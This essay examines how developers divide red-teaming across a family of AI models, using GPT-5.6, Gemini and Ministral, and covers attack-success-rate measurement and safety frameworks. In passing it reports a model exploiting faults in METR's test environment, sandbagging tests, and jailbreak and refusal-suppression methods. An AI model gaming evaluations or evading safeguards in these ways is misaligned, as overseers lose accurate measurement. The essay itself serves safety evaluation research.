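# Dividing red-team effort across a family of AI models: sizes, languages and what goes untested

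## What does red-teaming a family of models involve?

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, usually release them in families. The models in a family come out together or under one name, and differ mainly in size, cost or speed. The most capable model, usually the largest, is the flagship, and the others are siblings. Before a release, and often after it, the developer and outside specialists red-team the models, which means they search for failures by acting as an adversary would, by hand or with automated attackers. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues trace the term to the US military of the 1960s, which used it for exercises that modelled Soviet behaviour. Developers publish some of their findings in a system card, their report on a release's testing and safeguards.

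GPT-5.6, which OpenAI made generally available in July 2026, is a typical family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models named Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI set their launch prices in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) and cut two of them five weeks later in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026). The prices below are per million tokens (chunks of text), first for text the model reads and then for text it writes.

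| Model | Place in the family | Launch price | Price from 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Flagship | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 |
| Terra | Capable lower-cost model | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| Luna | Fastest and cheapest model | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

Sol now costs 25 times as much per token as Luna. OpenAI suggests that customers combine them, for instance by using Sol to plan software and Luna to write and test the code, so a single task may use more than one model in the family.

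In OpenAI's naming scheme, the number marks the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are tiers that can advance at their own pace. By September 2026 the flagship was a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes the new Sol as mid-priced. OpenAI then released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A low price does not imply low risk. According to *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026), OpenAI places Terra, a cheap model, at the higher of the two cybersecurity danger levels in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

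### How developers make a smaller sibling

The models in a family can be made in different ways. The simplest is separate pretraining, in which the developer trains a small network from scratch on a very large body of text. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B as examples. Both have about a billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, also called weights), and neither was trained with a larger model as teacher.

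In distillation, the smaller model trains on the outputs of a larger one, often on the probabilities that the larger model assigns to each possible next token. Google trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 this way. In pruning, the developer removes the parts of the larger model that seem to contribute least, then usually trains the remaining model further to recover lost performance. Meta used both methods for the small Llama 3.2 models, which it pruned from Llama 3.1 and then trained with distillation.

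*Ministral 3* (2026) documents one such family in unusual detail. The French developer Mistral began with a 24-billion-parameter parent. It removed the layers it measured as least important, narrowed the rest, and trained the resulting 14-billion-parameter model to match the parent's output probabilities. It then pruned that model to 8 billion parameters, and the 8-billion model to 3 billion, training each to match the same parent. The process used between 1 and 3 trillion tokens of text, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen 3. The parent's abilities did not shrink evenly. Between the parent and the smallest model, scores fell from 81.0 to 70.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 51.3 to 23.3 on MathVista, which sets mathematical problems with images. On MATH, a text-only mathematics test, all three smaller models scored higher than the parent.

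Quantisation stores a network's weights at lower numerical precision, without changing its structure, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) describes it as a common step in putting small models on phones and other devices with limited computing power, often together with a little additional training. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can quantise it and produce a variant that the original testers may never have seen.

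Models in the same family can also differ in their post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Mistral released each size of Ministral 3 as a base, an instruction-following and a reasoning model, nine models in all. The post-training also varied slightly by size. Standard fine-tuning for reasoning made the smallest model's output rambling and repetitive, so Mistral trained it with an additional teacher model.

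OpenAI describes the training of GPT-5.6 only in general terms and does not say whether Terra and Luna are distilled, pruned or separately trained. It does say that the models' safeguards differ. Sol and Terra run with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer, and OpenAI trains these separately for each model because the patterns of activity differ. Luna runs without them. A tester who attacks a model through the ordinary product is therefore testing that network together with its own set of filters.

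### Three kinds of testing, and what they cost

Developers use the term "red-teaming" loosely. Feffer and colleagues compared six published exercises and a large body of research and found no agreement on red-teaming's scope, methods or criteria for success. Reports often don't distinguish between three activities that are used to answer different questions.

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do in a dangerous field when testers try to draw out its best performance. Experts spend most of their time on writing the questions and finding out how well people do on them. For one biology test, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, with three troubleshooting questions for each. Twelve other experts then took the test, and OpenAI judged its models against their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. Once such a test exists as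 a benchmark (a fixed set of prompts run the same way on every model), running it on another model in the family takes little more than computing time. Other capability evaluations take substantial resources on every run. In its most open-ended cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI had Sol search for flaws in widely used software for days at a time, with many lines of investigation in parallel.

These evaluations also need special access, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, tested Sol with the biological content filters switched off, and also tested a "railfree" version. Even so, OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might bring out more ability.

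A safeguard test, by contrast, checks whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse, whatever the underlying model can do. Some of this is routine measurement. For example, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a set of difficult examples. Searching for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse, takes more resources. This is especially true of universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests without redesign. OpenAI's automated search for these used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, or about 80 years of computing on one A100.

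A safeguard test can reuse a capability benchmark. OpenAI ran the best attack from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its skill. The attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks against the original safeguards and on none after OpenAI strengthened them. That zero applies only to this one attack, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its own testing, often within hours.

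So machine time has not replaced skilled people. Four private red-teaming organisations also worked on GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI let them see the safety monitor's reasoning and live classifier results, which no ordinary attacker would have. This access helps experts get more done in each hour, but the developer has to build it and trust the people who receive it.

Open-ended red-teaming begins without a fixed question. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes campaigns in which testers got broad instructions and were free to explore. This is how testers of GPT-4o, a model that could speak, discovered that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. The cost is mostly people, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend choosing testers by profession, location and the languages they speak, among other things. When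 testers get access also matters. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal new risks while there is time to act, but some findings will be obsolete by release. Testing the finished product examines the version people use, but they are already using it by then.

Such a campaign produces examples of failures, which alone do not show how common a failure is, but they can be used to start a benchmark. Ahmad and colleagues describe how testers write a first set of prompts by hand and a model generates more from them. The developer can then run the larger set on any later model or on another model in the same family.

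### What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually summarize adversarial testing with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a judge scores as having obtained the harmful result. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model. If 12 out of 400 attempts succeed, the rate is 3%. If the attempts are independent, the uncertainty from chance alone gives a standard 95% interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%.

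Some studies count successes per request instead of per attempt, which can give a very different rate from the same data. Suppose the 400 attempts were 40 harmful requests tried ten times each. If the 12 successes came from 12 different requests, the attacker succeeded on 30% of the requests, but if they all came from two requests, the rate is 5%.

The number of tries matters because an attacker can repeat a request. A request that succeeds with probability *p* on one try succeeds at least once in *K* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 3%, the chance of at least one success is 26% in ten tries and 78% in fifty. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this effect in a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. One attack scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 sampled responses per request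 and the second had one.

The effect of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, depends on the number of tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment at different temperatures, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed, but raised many others from practically no chance of success to a small one, which becomes large over many tries.

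The attacker's methods and access can change the measured success rate even more. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks on two small Llama models. The first, an automated search for text that defeats refusals, succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time, as judged by a human annotator. The second, which requires access to the weights, suppresses refusal inside the network. Its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first attack's, depending on the model and the judge.

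The measured success rate of attacks also depends on which judge scores the responses. Wan and colleagues gave identical outputs to eight automated judges taken from published studies. For one model, the same 520 responses produced a success rate of 1.9% under one judge and 7.7% under another. The older Llama appeared more vulnerable than the other model under the first judge and safer under the second, though only the second difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Human labels showed little difference between the two models. Those labels came from a single annotator, and all the prompts were in English, so the study is better evidence that judges disagree than of which judge is right.

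Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers. At low rates the second term dominates. A judge with a false-positive rate of 3% would be expected to report 12 successes in 400 attempts on a model that had never once given way. Two siblings that write in different styles, or at different lengths, could draw different errors from the same judge, so a comparison within a family needs the judge checked on each model separately.

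### The grid of models, languages and harms

A rate also applies only to what the testers examined. Each combination of a model, a language and a type of harm is a cell, and the cells of a family form a grid. Three models, five languages and six types of harm make 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 cells. Current models also let users choose how long the model reasons before it answers, and testing at two of these settings would double the count to 180.

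At 400 attempts per cell, the 90-cell grid needs 36,000 attempts and judges that work in all five languages. A budget of 4,000 attempts, spread evenly, allows about 44 per cell. If attacks on a cell succeed 3% of the time, 44 attempts would give a clean result (no failures found) about one time in four.

Testers rarely spread their effort evenly. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced teams with limited time kept to harms that were easy to produce, so areas harder to attack may have gone completely untested. Specialists tested more thoroughly, but on the risks the developer had chosen them for. Language also limits coverage. Testing for biological weapons risks in a low-resource language, one with little text available for training and few specialist testers, requires someone who knows both the language and the biology, and there may be hardly anyone to hire.

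A developer may make a proxy claim for a cell it leaves empty, which is a statement that results on one model stand in for tests not run on another. OpenAI did this when it ruled out the highest cybersecurity danger level for Terra and Luna based on Sol's results and the two models' lower scores on simpler tests. Such a claim depends on transfer, the degree to which a result on one model holds for another.

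## Why does the largest model get the deepest testing?

The main argument for testing the largest model most deeply is that the smaller models in its family shouldn't be able to do anything dangerous that it can't do. If that is true, and the largest model is too weak to cause serious harm, then the smaller ones are too, and the developer pays for one expensive evaluation instead of three or more.

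Let C(m) be the most dangerous help that model m can give in some field, such as cybersecurity, when skilled people use the best available methods to draw it out. Let T be the level at which the developer considers that help dangerous. Then:

if C(small) ≤ C(large) and C(large) < T, then C(small) < T.

The argument works in one direction only. If the flagship is at or above T, a sibling could be on either side of it.

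Google relied on its tests of Gemini 3 Pro when it approved Gemini 3 Flash for release, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025). In those tests, Pro reached none of the "critical capability levels" in Google's safety framework, which Google DeepMind defines as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google judged Flash to be less capable than Pro and therefore unlikely to reach any of them either.

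OpenAI's highest cybersecurity level, Critical, covers models that can produce working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. In OpenAI's days-long test on widely used software, GPT-5.6 Sol found memory errors and gained partial control over some of them, but never built a complete working exploit. To extend that result to Terra and Luna, OpenAI compared the three models on tests that needed fewer resources, including 63 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string. Sol solved 96.7%, Terra fewer and Luna the fewest. The models ranked in the same order on a separate set of 869 exploit-writing challenges.

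The weak point of this comparison is that short exercises may not measure what matters in a long campaign. In the long campaign, Sol mainly struggled to judge which leads deserved more work, and a short exercise hardly tests that. Still, the argument depends only on ranking the two models correctly. Luna did worse than Sol on every shorter task, so it would be surprising if it had better judgement over several days, and the bound holds reasonably well here.

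### Does capability always rise with size?

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* how Microsoft's red team uses a model's size to choose what to test. Larger models can often read instructions written in base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, while a smaller model may not understand them. The researchers call the smaller model "capability constrained" and consider testing it with encoded attacks a waste of effort. They also expect smaller models to have only rudimentary knowledge of cybersecurity and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and suggest that testers may be able to skip those fields.

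That advice dates from January 2025, and small models have improved greatly since. Google reports that Gemini 3 Flash significantly outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model from the previous generation. On OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercises, Terra beat GPT-5.5, the model that Sol replaced. Size is therefore a guide to capability only among models of the same generation. OpenAI updates its tiers separately, so it may sell a large older model alongside a newer, more capable small one.

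Even within a generation, the largest model doesn't always score highest. OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to decide whether GPT-5.6 could help a novice create a known biological threat. It set an indicative threshold for each test based on how human experts performed.

| Test | Threshold | Highest GPT-5.6 score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.5% | Sol |
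| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 43.5% | Sol |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 84.1% | Terra |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.0% | Sol |

Terra's lead on the third test is weak evidence that it has more knowledge than Sol. The test has only 60 questions, so a score near 84% has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. Refusals also count as correct answers, to avoid underestimating a model that could answer but refuses. A model could therefore score highest just by refusing more often. OpenAI suggests the test may be saturated, meaning it is now too easy to separate strong models. But if the tests can't separate the models, they also can't establish the ranking that the bound depends on.

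A developer can also train a smaller model for a particular job. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding", which are close to the skills needed for cyberattacks. Google cleared it mainly on the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Flash showed no meaningful new capabilities and no material increase in performance in the risk areas its framework covers. Google didn't claim that Flash was less capable. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached an alert threshold for cybersecurity, Google also ran extra cybersecurity tests on Flash itself and found it below the critical level.

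"No material increase" is a weaker premise than "less capable" because the new model may exceed the old one by some small amount ε. The argument therefore works only if the tested model is below the threshold by more than ε. If a developer cleared a series of n models, each by comparison with the one before, the last could exceed the fully tested model by as much as n × ε. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* compares the new model with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google had evaluated under its framework, so the series has only one step. But both are Flash models, so the argument no longer depends on size.

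Tools can also change which model in a family is the most dangerous. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that a safe model can become dangerous when a product connects it to tools such as code execution or payment systems, or to other AI models that are safe on their own. Testing a flagship as a plain chatbot therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the risk from a sibling that can run code. To set that limit, testers must give the flagship every tool the sibling will have.

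Testers must also give the largest model enough attempts, because an attacker can afford many more tries with a small one. Suppose that Sol succeeds at a task on 10% of tries and Luna on 1%, and that each try uses the same number of tokens. At OpenAI's current prices, 25 tries with Luna cost the same as one with Sol. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of the 25 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%, compared with 10% for the single try with Sol. Extra tries help only if Luna can sometimes do the task and the attacker can recognise a success, as with an exploit that either runs or doesn't. The flagship's results still set an upper bound for the smaller model if testers give the flagship a very large budget, but they may not if both models were measured on only a few tries each.

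### How hard did the testers push the flagship?

Testers observe only E(large), the most dangerous help they managed to get, which may be lower than C(large). A clean capability result shows that E(large) is below T, but the argument holds only if C(large) is also below T. So the shortfall in the testing, C(large) − E(large), must be smaller than the margin, T − E(large). Even mediocre testing is enough if the flagship is far below the threshold, but if it is close, the argument depends on how good the testers were.

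The margin between a model's score and a danger threshold is hard to judge. In one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology, a model predicts which altered versions of a virus shell will assemble properly. Sol's predictions had a correlation of 0.529 with the laboratory results, against a threshold of 0.600. That looks fairly close, but GPT-5.5, a generation earlier, scored 0.528, so progress on this test has been slight. The threshold is also provisional and based on expert advice. If experts later decide that 0.5 is enough to be dangerous, Sol's score will no longer fall below the threshold.

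When a model rarely succeeds, a small sample leaves its true success rate very uncertain. Irregular, a security company, gave Sol 197 problems in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. If those nine were a random sample of problems that hard, Sol's true success rate on such problems could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence.

A model can also lower its own score by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave Sol an incentive to answer wrongly in one test, and its accuracy didn't drop. METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, but Sol exploited faults in the test environment so often that METR didn't consider its measurement robust. It judged Sol's ability to automate AI research partly from other evidence. OpenAI and its partners looked for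 ways their tests might mislead, which makes the results more credible, but one important measurement remained unreliable.

The amount of reasoning effort used in a test matters too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for new versions of Sol and Luna released in August, the company runs capability evaluations at maximum reasoning effort and everyday safety tests at the lowest setting, which covers most use. A flagship that answers quickly might well do worse than a smaller model that reasons for a long time, so only results at maximum effort can serve as an upper bound for the rest of the family.

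If another model in the family has open weights, anyone can download it and train it further. Wang and colleagues argue that testers should assume real attackers will do this, and note that a few rounds of training are generally enough to break a model's safeguards. Further training might also add knowledge that the original model lacked. Testing a flagship behind a company's own service with only clever prompts therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how dangerous a small open model could become after an attacker retrains it on dangerous material. To set that limit, the developer would need to retrain the flagship in the same way and test it again.

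### What happens when the flagship is over the threshold?

The GPT-5.6 family also contains a case where the argument fails. OpenAI has a level below Critical called High. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and use of important software flaws. In biology, it reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI treats Sol, the flagship, as High in both fields, so C(small) ≤ C(large) doesn't establish whether a smaller model also reaches High.

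So OpenAI had to look at the smaller models' own results. All three models passed its High threshold on the capture-the-flag exercises and the expert threshold on the virology test. OpenAI rated the whole family High in both fields, the first time it had given that rating to the smaller, faster members of a family. A developer that assumed without testing that a small model was safer than a flagship rated High would have released Terra and Luna with too little protection.

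If the siblings are no more capable than the flagship, a developer can cautiously skip the extra tests by giving them all the flagship's rating and equally strict safeguards. This saves testers' time but makes the small models less useful. OpenAI says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that they can get in the way of harmless users. It chose instead to match the safeguards to each model's abilities, so it needs to know what those abilities are.

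The bound therefore becomes less useful as flagships improve. In July 2026, Sol was below the Critical level, which was enough to show that Terra and Luna were below it too. No flagship result could have shown the same for GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI places at Critical.

### Willingness and mistakes

C(m) measures what a model can do, so the bound doesn't cover whether a model refuses harmful requests or behaves badly without being asked. There is no obvious reason for these to depend on size. When OpenAI tested responses to severe biological requests, 94.3% of Sol's were acceptable, 95.0% of Terra's and 94.6% of Luna's. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, which they point out may make them easier to manipulate as well as more helpful. Testers need to measure whether attackers find small models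 easier to break.

Google's practice reflects this limit. It relied on Pro's results for severe dangers, but it ran automated content-safety tests on Gemini 3 Flash itself and had specialist teams red-team the model by hand. It compared the results with those for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the previous Flash model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* records that specialists also red-teamed an even cheaper model directly.

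Smaller models tend to be riskier when the harm comes from mistakes. OpenAI finds that its larger models generally make fewer factual errors than its smaller ones. On a test of answers for clinicians, the August version of Sol scored 54.0 and that of Luna 44.1, after an adjustment for length. Because Sol is the better of the two, a good result for Sol gives no assurance about Luna. If errors always fell as models got larger, it would make sense to test the smallest model first, because if it made few enough mistakes, the larger ones would too.

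### Practical reasons for starting with the flagship

Even a developer that doubts the bound has reason to send its best testers to the largest model, because specialists are the scarcest resource. Bullwinkel and colleagues use language models to judge simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but find them less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In several operations, they needed specialists to assess answers that neither they nor a language model could evaluate. Ahmad and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because testers will need more knowledge to judge the answers of more capable models and will have to work harder to break more robust ones.

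The time before a launch is also short. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations access on 3 June 2026 and published the system card 36 days later, on 9 July. Splitting that time equally among three models would have left 12 days for each, in which the testers had to find weaknesses, report them, wait for OpenAI's changes and attack again. They would have repeated some of that work on models with similar training and filters. It seems more efficient to spend all 36 days on one model, provided that somebody later checks how much of the result applies to the others.

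New abilities usually appear in the flagship first, and human red-teamers are best at examining new abilities. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI sets a campaign's priorities based on where it expects capability gains, past problems with its content policies, and the system's expected uses. They find outside testers most valuable when a model has new abilities, tools or ways of interacting with users, because reliable benchmarks don't exist yet. For example, testers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as base64, which led OpenAI to build further evaluations of hidden communication between models.

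Bullwinkel and colleagues reach a similar view from Microsoft's experience. By October 2024 their team had completed more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products, too many to test entirely by hand. They see benchmarks as a way to compare many models on harms already understood, and red-teaming as a way to find new harms. In one operation, they connected a state-of-the-art model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam from beginning to end. A team that can do only a few such investigations will tend to choose the model most likely to reveal new harms.

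Models in a family also share components, so work on one can improve the others. Google built Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to Pro's documentation for the training data. OpenAI monitors conversations with all three GPT-5.6 models using the same two-stage system. A classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics, then a second model decides whether to block the answer. If testers attacking Sol find a way past the second model, the fix also protects Luna's users. But this benefit is limited to the parts the models share. Sol has classifiers that monitor its internal activity and Luna doesn't, so an attack those classifiers stop on Sol might still work on Luna.

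### The case for testing the small models

One criterion that Ahmad and colleagues describe is expected use, and by that standard the small models often come first. In August 2026 OpenAI gave people on its free and cheapest paid plans a new default model for everyday chats, and those on more expensive plans the updated Sol. The system card covers only Sol and Luna, which implies that the new default is Luna. Google offers Gemini 3.5 Flash in its Gemini app and its search engine's AI mode. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) describes a still cheaper model, designed for large volumes of work such as translation and classification. Many of the people who encounter failures in these families will be using a model that received less expert attention than the flagship.

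The harm a model causes depends on how often people use it, how often it fails and how bad each failure is. The capability bound limits only how bad a failure can be, and only when someone obtains dangerous help. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that a system doesn't need to be state-of-the-art to cause harm. The same model might help one customer write fiction and another summarise patient records, where a mistake is much more dangerous. They also argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it by accident than when an attacker has worked to obtain it, and that most safety research overlooks such accidents.

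Some small models run on private computers and phones. If their weights are public, the developer can't monitor conversations, ban an account or force anyone to install a corrected version. The developer can fix a weakness found in its flagship after release on its own servers, but a downloaded model with the same weakness may remain in use for years. This is a good reason to test an open small model thoroughly before release, even if it is much less capable than the flagship.

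Defenders of the usual approach can reply that the worst misuse takes only one capable attacker, however many people use a model, and that attacker will want the most capable model available. A small model's failures will be more common but mostly less serious, and developers can measure many of them with little effort. For example, OpenAI runs its benchmarks for hate, extremism and self-harm on Luna as well as Sol. On this view, scarce specialists should focus on severe dangers and leave everyday failures to automated tests.

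This reply is strong for severe dangers, but it assumes that attackers can get the flagship to help them. If the flagship's safeguards stop them, the most useful model is the most capable one that will still answer. When OpenAI's safeguards block a request, the user is given an easy way to retry it on a less capable model. This is a sensible remedy for harmless users, and the lower capability limits what anyone else can gain. But an attacker who fails with Sol can also switch easily, and how much help they then get depends on the less capable model's own abilities and safeguards.

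Automated tests also can't handle all the everyday failures. Members of Microsoft's red team have played people in distress in long conversations with models, including users who had lost a loved one or talked about harming themselves. The team is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the answers, because people may disagree about which ones are acceptable. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, 91.1% of the August Luna's responses complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the previous default model. Sol scored 90.1%, but OpenAI says it saw no increase in bad responses when it tried Sol with real users. It was still investigating why the two kinds of test gave different results. That requires people who can read the conversations and understand what went wrong, and for Luna the answer affects everyone on the free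 plan.

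## What do safety frameworks and laws require for smaller models?

A developer can usually release a smaller model from the same family as a well-tested flagship without new adversarial testing and without breaking any rules. Company safety frameworks base testing requirements mainly on a model's capability, while laws start from the computing power used to train it and the developer's revenue. A small distilled model tends to fall below most of these thresholds.

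A hypothetical model family illustrates where the thresholds fall. The flagship has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 70 trillion tokens. The developer then distilled it into a mid-sized model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and a small one, with 8 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. By the usual approximation, training a model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running it takes two. Because the flagship has to process every token the smaller models learn from, the computation used to train them can be counted with or without the flagship's share.

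| Model | Operations in its own training | With the teacher's work added |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 2.1 × 10^26 | no teacher |
| Mid-sized sibling | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Small sibling | 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^24 |

Suppose also that the developer earns more than $500 million a year, that its flagship model can give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and that the small model scores far lower on every test of dangerous capability.

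### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated release with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing safeguards report addresses the risk. The thresholds are the High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, but it doesn't define "frontier" by size or computing power. It covers distilled models only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

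According to a footnote in OpenAI's framework, sibling models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from a parent below High "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This turns the capability bound into a rule. But OpenAI can't notice an unexpected increase without measuring the sibling's capability, and the framework sets no minimum test for models it doesn't cover.

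In the example the flagship is High in biology, so the footnote doesn't apply. The small sibling could still be exempt from a full assessment if an existing report already covers its risks. This would be true if the flagship's safeguards report covers the risks of a High model, and the sibling runs behind the same safeguards and has no plausible chance of reaching Critical. The case for an exemption is much weaker if the sibling has fewer safeguards, as Luna does compared with Sol. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own senior staff, settles ambiguous cases.

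Changing how people can use a model can also trigger an assessment. OpenAI's examples include letting customers fine-tune it and releasing its weights. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, its testers should consider fine-tuning the model to approximate what an attacker could do. A small open model with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold may therefore need more thorough testing than a stronger model that stays on the company's servers.

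Even a model covered by the framework doesn't automatically get human red-teaming. It must go through automated capability tests, and the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming. For a model at High, OpenAI must also show that its safeguards work. It lists automated and expert red-teaming as examples of possible evidence, but stresses that the examples are not a definitive checklist. It brings in outside testers when it judges that a release warrants them and they are available.

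The advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

These rules may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still referred readers to the April 2025 update. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI presents this as its procedure for frontier models, so it is unclear how much new testing a small distilled model would need.

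### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes its fullest assessment in a risk report every three to six months and no longer ties it to individual releases. Each report must cover every model, including small ones, that is publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. For each model, Anthropic must report the results of its capability evaluations and its alignment evaluations (tests of how the model tends to behave) and describe its safeguards.

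Anthropic's framework doesn't exempt small models, but its risk reports may not cover them until months after release. Suppose Anthropic sets 1 January as the cutoff for models covered in one report, publishes that report on 31 January and publishes the next on 31 July. A small model released on 2 January could be on sale for almost seven months before a risk report covers it. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner only if a new public model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. A small model doesn't meet that condition if it is less capable than a model from the same family that Anthropic has already analysed.

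The policy also lets Anthropic analyse similar models together, as long as it justifies the grouping. It doesn't specify how similar they must be or which tests each member of a group needs, so much depends on how well Anthropic explains its groupings. The chapter on misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section of about a page on models other than the two main ones.

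For the invented flagship, which can help novices with biological weapons, Anthropic's plan includes continued red-teaming and rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks. The small sibling can't give that help, so this part of the plan doesn't apply to it. Anthropic would need some evaluation results on the sibling for the next risk report, but it could meet that requirement without asking anyone to attack the model by hand.

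Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' AI.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on regular early-warning tests, with alert thresholds set below its critical capability levels. If a model reaches a critical level, a corporate governance body must decide that the case for its safety is adequate before general release. A smaller model can rely on an earlier model's assessment if it shows no material increase in performance, as Gemini 3.5 Flash did with Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The invented small sibling would easily meet this condition, though Google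 itself judges what counts as material.

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's requires testing in any particular language. A flagship tested only in English could satisfy either one, and a sibling model that relied on the flagship's results would have the same gap.

### The European Union's rule on similar models

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, including through "adversarial testing". A developer can argue that a model above this threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

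The flagship is far above the 10^25 threshold. The small sibling is below it whether or not the teacher's computing is counted, so the Act requires no adversarial test unless the Commission designates the model. The mid-sized sibling is below the threshold if only its own training counts, but at about twice the threshold if the teacher's computing is added. The Commission's guidelines count computing used to generate synthetic training data, and a teacher's outputs plausibly qualify as such data.

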